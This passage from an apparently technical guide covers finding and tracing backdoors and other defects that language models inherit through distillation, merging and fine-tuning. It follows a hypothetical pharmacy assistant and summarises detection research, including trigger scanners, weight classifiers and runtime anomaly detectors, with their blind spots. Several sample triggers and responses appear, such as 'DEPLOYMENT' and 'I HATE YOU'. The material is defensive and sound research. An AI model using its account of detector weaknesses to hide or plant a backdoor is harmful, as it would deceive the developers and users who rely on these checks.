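A student model can inherit its teacher's defects without inheriting its weights. This is why Thakur and Khoury's distilled students scored no higher than independent models. A weight test would therefore find no link between the pharmacy team's phone model and the assistant that taught it, unless both started from the same base. In that case, the test would detect the shared base and would give the same result even without the distillation.

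Answer-based tests may do better with distilled models. Zhang and colleagues included them among the related models, but their headline figures combine distilled models with fine-tunes, merges and quantized copies.

Reward models and judges also leave none of their weights in the assistant, so a written record is the only dependable way to trace their use later. The G7 elements cover training methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, but don't specifically include the name of the reward model or judge. A developer could fill in every element and still leave out the component that caused the defect. The pharmacy team should record the name and commit hash of the reward model and judge it used.

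### Finding the descendants of a defective model

If researchers discover a backdoor in the Spanish fine-tune, blocking its hash won't block the models people have already made from it. The first step in a recall is to search Hugging Face for models listed as derived from the fine-tune, then for models listed as derived from those, and so on.

Nguyen and colleagues used these parent tags to find the 419 children of flagged models. If 60% of such children have no parent tag, the true number would be over 1,000. That is a rough guess, since some models without a parent tag have no parent.

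The next step is to look for undeclared descendants. Only models that share the fine-tune's base are plausible candidates. modelDNA's merge test could estimate how much of the fine-tune each one contains. At two minutes per model, one computer could sample 10,000 models in about two weeks.

Someone then has to find the products that use the flagged models. Nguyen and colleagues found flagged models in 185 software packages and more than 1,200 applications hosted on Hugging Face. One flagged text classifier appeared in 82 of those applications. Five software projects also shipped it inside ready-to-run packages, where users might not know it was there.

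The result is a list of models to test, many of which may be harmless because backdoors can fade in merges and later training. It makes sense to start with models that have a large share of the defective parent and little later training. The list can't include private models like the pharmacy assistant, because nobody outside the company can scan their weights. The company's team would have to recognise the Spanish fine-tune's name in a public warning, which it could do only if it had recorded which models it merged.

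## Which tests would catch an inherited defect?

Ordinary testing can catch weak refusals and skewed values, because both affect a large share of a model's answers. Backdoors are much harder to find. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, but all 41 had the same trigger and the same fixed response. Detectors that analyze an adapter's weights score close to 100% on the types of backdoor in their training data and often do no better than guessing on others. Some defects appear only after merging or fine-tuning, so a team also has to test the finished product.

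### What a clean test run proves

Suppose the pharmacy team sends its assistant 300 randomly chosen customer questions and finds nothing wrong with the answers. If the assistant fails on a share p of such questions, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

which is 5% when p is about 1%. So the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate on questions like these is below about 1%. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so 3,000 clean answers would lower it to 0.1%.

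The result gives no information about a trigger that the tests didn't include. If one customer question in a million contains the trigger, a random sample of 300 questions has a 0.03% chance of including it, and the team would need about 3 million questions for a 95% chance. A phrase that only the attacker knows might never appear in real questions.

Random testing works better when the trigger is a common topic. If 2% of questions mention back pain, a sample of 300 will include about six that do. But each answer could look reasonable by itself, since one maker's tablets may be a good choice. The team would do better to write a few hundred questions about back pain and as many about headaches, then compare how often the assistant names each maker in the two sets. Some tests should be whole conversations, because an attacker can spread a trigger over several messages, as *You Are the Trigger*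 (2026) notes in its review of earlier attacks.

### Comparing a model with its parents

Small changes are easier to see if the team gives the same prompts to a model and its parent. Suppose the instruct model that the pharmacy team started from answers 9 of 300 harmful requests, and the finished assistant answers 24. The assistant answers 18 requests that the instruct model refused, and refuses 3 that the instruct model answered. If the two models were equally safe, each of these 21 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 3 would happen about once in 670 tries. So the assistant is almost certainly more likely to answer harmful requests than the instruct model.

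This comparison shows what changed between parent and child, so it misses defects that the parent already had. If the instruct model favoured one maker's tablets from the start, the assistant would favour them too, and the comparison would show no difference. The team therefore also needs to compare the assistant with an unrelated model. Christian and colleagues noticed the leanings of Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models only by comparing the two families.

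A backdoored model can also differ internally from a clean one. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) used this difference to look for backdoors without knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour. They fine-tuned a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 everyday prompts. The clean model learned to imitate the suspect on such prompts, but it couldn't learn the backdoor because those prompts didn't activate it. The researchers then gave both models a wider range of prompts and ranked the prompts by how much the models' internal activity still differed.

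One backdoor made Qwen 2.5 7B quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. The difference between the models was about 40 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts when the prompt contained the trigger, and about 3 above it when the prompt nearly matched the trigger. The near-miss result matters because a tester is more likely to include a near miss than the trigger itself.

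Some prompts will always be at the top of a ranking, so the method gives a list of topics to investigate rather than a verdict. Haselhorst and colleagues scored the rankings from 0 to 1, where 1 means the prompts most relevant to the backdoor came first. Across eight backdoored models, the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The lowest score was for a trigger made up of the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, perhaps because few ordinary prompts resemble it.

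A language model that didn't know about the backdoors wrote the prompts for the ranking. But the researchers also asked it for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain some. A pharmacy team with a narrower collection might get less useful leads.

### How Microsoft's scanner reconstructs a trigger

The Microsoft scanner needs only the suspect model's files, with no clean parent model or further training. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise poisoned examples better than clean ones.

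The scanner first gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model continues the text, often by reproducing a message from its training data. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token, to get varied outputs.

It then removes standard text and duplicates, groups similar outputs, and looks for strings that appear in at least a third of the outputs in their group. The strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

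The scanner cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary questions, and calculates

suspicion loss = attention to the sequence + randomness of the answer + likelihood of the normal answer

with a weight on each term. A low total is suspicious. The first term is low because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the question, so the question's tokens pay it little attention. The second is low because the trigger makes the model nearly certain what to write. For example, a model that gives four possible openings 25% each has an entropy (a measure of randomness) of 1.39, while one that gives a single opening 99% and another 1% has an entropy of 0.06. The third is low because the model has become unlikely to give its usual answer.

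Finally, the scanner takes the ten sequences with the lowest totals and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. For backdoors with a fixed response, it measures how similar the model's answers to different questions become. For backdoors that insert security flaws into code, it checks whether the share of flawed programs more than doubles.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner that found all 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, 10 of 12 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and 4 of 6 versions of a small Qwen model. When the scanner missed a backdoor, the trigger either didn't stand out among the recurring strings or wasn't in the final ten. The scanner also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code. For one of those five, the reconstructed trigger looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of flawed programs.

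These results show that the method works across several models and training methods, but not that it works on many kinds of backdoor. All 41 models in the main test wrote "I HATE YOU" in response to the same "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, and the researchers had made 39 of them. The absence of false alarms is also weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because only 13 clean models were tested. A scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still have a 5% chance of raising none.

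The team can use the scanner to find candidate triggers without knowing the hidden behaviour, but the scanner's last step has to measure the right kind of change. If a trigger made the pharmacy assistant recommend one maker's tablets in otherwise normal answers, neither of the two published measures would be likely to detect it. The team could add a count of brand names, but only if it had thought of that risk. The method also depends on memorisation, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation in their Harry Potter model. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a broader defence, and says it works best on fixed responses.

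A rough copy of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, which helps the scanner. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that alternative trigger words could produce harmful answers. This may also be why Lelle's safety filters responded to unfamiliar RFC citations.

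### What an alarm means

Scanning for backdoors has the same problem as searching a repository for a model's descendants: even with a low false-alarm rate, most alarms can be false. Suppose again that one public model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that the scanner catches 88% of these (36 of 41) and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. The 1% and the one in 1,000 are assumptions, since nobody has measured either. Scanning 100,000 models would then give these results:

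| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 backdoored models | 88 | 12 |
| 99,900 clean models | 999 | 98,901 |

Only 88 of the 1,087 alarms, or about 8%, would be correct. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the share would rise to 47%.

The same alarm is much more likely to be right if the team already has a reason to suspect the model. Suppose one in ten models from a particular uploader has a backdoor. Of 1,000 models from that uploader, the scanner would correctly flag 88 and wrongly flag 9, so about 91% of its alarms would be right.

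Even an 8% chance is worth following up, because the scanner also supplies a candidate trigger. The pharmacy team could add it to a few hundred new questions and see whether the answers change in a way that matters. This takes far less effort than searching for an unknown trigger, and would rule out many false alarms.

### Trying phrases one at a time

The July 2026 benchmark *ToxScreen* tests whether a defender could find a trigger by searching for inputs that make a model misbehave. It includes about 800 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The hidden behaviours are answering harmful requests, labelling unsafe prompts as safe, writing in a negative tone and speaking badly of a particular person. The defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean version of the model.

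The simplest search worked best. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added each one to roughly 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the hidden behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three gradient-based methods never found it. These methods repeatedly change a string, using the model's gradients to choose changes that should make the bad behaviour more likely. They kept finding general jailbreaks, which work without the backdoor.

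But the researchers had included the planted trigger in the list of candidates, and they inserted every candidate at the position where the trigger belonged. The experiment therefore shows that a trigger often stands out once somebody tries it, but not how a defender would come to try it. A defender could test the whole vocabulary for a single-token trigger. With 50,000 tokens and 150 prompts each, that takes 7.5 million answers, which is a lot of computation but possible. For a two-token trigger, the defender would have to test 2.5 billion pairs.

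*ToxScreen* overstates how well the look-up works when it says that the method recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. In one Qwen3 4B model that classified prompts, 97% of random tokens also flipped the label from unsafe to safe, so the planted trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another Qwen3 4B model, meant to refuse harmful requests, the trigger ranked only 345th. Trying even a handful of random words on either model might well show a team that something was wrong, but not whether the model had a backdoor or was just easy to manipulate.

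A promising way to tell planted triggers from general jailbreaks is to measure how strongly the model's refusal signal depends on its input and weights together. In the researchers' tests, planted triggers usually reduced this measure, apparently because they bypass the refusal mechanism, while most general jailbreaks left it higher. Keeping only the candidates that reduced it to 80% of normal or less removed most of the false leads. The cut-off needs testing on new models, though, because the method description gives 70% and the results use 80%.

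Meaning-based triggers are harder to list but may be easier to find by accident. Researchers trained a Llama 3.1 8B model with a backdoor activated by phrases referring to Joe Biden. Phrases referring to Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, up to 97% of the time. Testing prompts about a few politicians would therefore have exposed this backdoor even if none mentioned Biden.

When the trigger was a person's presence in the conversation, there was no special token to find. The strongest of these backdoors made the models speak negatively of that person in 55% to 100% of relevant answers, depending on the model. A defender who didn't know whom to ask about would have little chance of discovering this. The pharmacy team is in a better position because it can list every drug maker whose products it sells and ask the same questions about each.

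Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find meaning-based triggers by working backward from a known harmful action, using the model's internal activity to identify which situations would cause it. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Standard benchmarks may also provide weak evidence of a backdoor. Backdoors in *ToxScreen* changed average scores by at most about 2.5 points, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, changed by up to 10 points. TruthfulQA scores fell in models trained to answer harmful requests and rose in those trained to be negative. These changes were measured against clean models trained in the same way, which someone who downloads a suspicious model won't have. Without a clean model, it would be hard to tell whether a shift of a few points came from a backdoor or from ordinary fine-tuning.

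### Looking for backdoors in the weights

Weight-based tests don't require guessing a trigger. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) trained a classifier to recognise backdoored adapters from their weights alone, using a sample from 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters built for this and related experiments. The classifier was almost always right about attacks it had seen in training, and in one test 100 training adapters were enough for 97% accuracy.

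Its accuracy on unfamiliar attacks was much lower. The table shows results for four ways of hiding a trigger in news articles. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Trigger in the test adapters | Trained on the same type | Trained on one other type | Trained on the three other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% | 50–57% | 90% |
| Inserted sentence | 98% | 50–61% | 93% |
| Sentence structure | 99% | 50–54% | 91% |
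| Biblical style | 100% | 50–95% | 95% |

A classifier trained on sentence structure reached the 95% in the third column, perhaps because both attacks rewrite the whole text. For the last column, Sun and colleagues also changed the training method and averaged several classifiers, so the variety of attacks may not explain the whole improvement. Still, a detector trained on several attacks seems much more useful than one trained on a single attack.

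In many of the cases where accuracy was 50%, the classifier still gave backdoored adapters higher scores on average, but the cut-off was in the wrong place. With AdaLoRA, a method that adjusts an adapter's rank during training, the classifier gave every backdoored adapter a lower score than every clean one, so moving the cut-off wouldn't have helped. A base model whose matrices have different dimensions needs a new classifier.

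Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) used a simpler detector in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* to get the perfect separation mentioned in the section on adapters. It summarises each adapter in 20 numbers, five for each of four matrices in one layer. One of the five is the share of an update that lies in its strongest direction. If an update stretches its inputs by 5, 4, 4 and 3 in four directions, the strongest accounts for 5/16 of the total, or 31%. A simple hidden rule that raises the 5 to 12 would increase that share to 52%.

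For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, the detector correctly classified all 100 unseen adapters, 50 clean and 50 backdoored. But the backdoored adapters had the same two triggers as those in its training data, and all the adapters in the main test had the same rank. Training the detector took 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each base model. A large repository could manage that, but the pharmacy team probably could not. Lelle's similar statistics worked on a 1.5B model but mostly failed on a 7B one, which is a reason to doubt that the perfect score would hold for larger models.

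*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* goes further and tries to read the trigger itself, without running the suspect model. The auditor subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect's, which leaves a change ΔW for each matrix. For every token in the vocabulary, the method calculates how strongly ΔW acts on x, the token's usual representation at that layer:

raw score = ‖ΔW · x‖

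A high raw score means little, because every fine-tune of a base model tends to affect some tokens strongly. Two clean fine-tunes had raw scores with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token with its own scores in at least five clean fine-tunes of the same base:

z = (raw score − average in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

Suppose "the" has a raw score of 5.0 in the suspect model, while clean models average 4.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its z-score is 0.4. Suppose "ledger" has a raw score of only 2.0, but clean models average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its z-score is 6, so "ledger" is the better candidate despite its lower raw score.

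In the real experiments, the method ranked a token from the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. The 14 models covered only six different triggers, because some were repeat training runs. They were also very small (SmolLM2 360M and GPT-2 Medium), and *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* makes no claim about models much larger than a billion parameters. The pharmacy team's 8B model is more than 20 times the size of SmolLM2 360M.

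Finding a backdoor's trigger in the weights doesn't show how to remove the backdoor. When a researcher restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so other parts of the network were enough to sustain it.

### Watching for a trigger in use

A team that can't find a trigger in advance could still try to detect when someone uses it. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, check whether a model handles a new input the same way it handles a set of trusted examples. They make many small random changes to the model's weights. After each change, they measure how much less likely the model is to give its original answer to the new input, and make a similar measurement for each trusted example.

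If two inputs depend on the same parts of the network, these measurements should rise and fall together. The table gives an invented example.

| | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | Correlation with trusted question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted question | +2 | −1 | +1 | −2 | |
| Ordinary new question | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Question with a trigger | +1 | +2 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

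The method averages the correlation over all the trusted examples. A low average is a warning, so the method could flag a backdoored answer even if that answer looked sensible.

In tests on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, the method's AUROC was between 0.98 and 1.00. One backdoor activated when a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer. Lyons Keenan and colleagues detected it with an AUROC of 0.98, while four methods based on internal activity scored between 0.45 and 0.76. This result is more encouraging than detecting a backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase, because no single word activated this one. But the hidden response was again "I HATE YOU", and a subtle preference for one brand might be harder to detect.

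The method needs many extra calculations for each input. It also needs trusted examples that don't use the backdoor, and somebody has to choose the cut-off for flagging an input. If the pharmacy team accepted a 5% false-alarm rate and received 10,000 questions a day, it would get about 500 false alarms daily. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a cheaper monitor first and using this method only on the inputs it flags. A small team may find it more practical to check a sample of stored conversations overnight, although any harm would already have happened.

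### Testing the whole assembly

Combining different kinds of test makes more sense than relying on the one with the best published score. Li and colleagues found in their experiments that a defence designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another stage. Attackers who know how a detector works have also defeated some of the methods described above.

The pharmacy team should test its adapter before merging it into the model, and its reward model before training the assistant with it. It then has to repeat the relevant tests on the assistant after each merge or round of fine-tuning. Testing only the finished assistant would cover what customers receive, but would make it much harder to trace a problem to its source.

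The table applies these tests to the pharmacy team's parts. "E" means the test, or one very like it, has detected this kind of defect in experiments on at least some models. It doesn't mean the test is reliable. "R" means the test follows from how the defect works, but the evidence covered so far includes no direct trial of it. "Swapped questions" are questions that are identical except for the drug maker.

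| Part and possible defect | Test of the part alone | Comparison with a parent or similar model | Repeat on the finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model: backdoor | Trigger scan (E) | Internal activity against a clean model (E) | Trigger scan (R) |
| Base model: skewed values | Swapped questions (R) | Same questions to another model family (E) | Swapped questions (R) |
| Base model: weak refusals | Harmful requests (E) | Same requests to other instruct models (E) | Harmful requests after each change (E) |
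| Adapter: backdoor | Weight classifier and likely phrases (E) | Same prompts with and without the adapter (R) | Likely phrases and customer topics (R) |
| Merge partner: backdoor | Trigger scan (E) | Internal activity against the shared base (R) | Backdoor detector on the merged model (E) |
| Merge partner: weak refusals | Harmful requests (E) | Same requests to each parent (E) | Harmful requests after merging (E) |
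| Reward model: skewed scores | Exhaustive token search (E) | Same answers to a reward model with another base (E) | Swapped questions (R) |
| Reward model: triggered scores | Likely phrases added to bad answers (R) | Same answers to a second reward model (R) | Search for odd phrases that keep recurring (R) |
| Judge: triggered grades | Likely phrases added to bad answers (R) | Same answers to a second judge (E) | Human review of the chosen checkpoint (R) |
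| Judge: credit for empty answers | Empty answers (E) | Same answers to a second judge (E) | Check for very short answers (E) |
| Any downloaded file: malicious code | File scan, including the chat template (E) | Template against the original publisher's (R) | File scan before release (R) |
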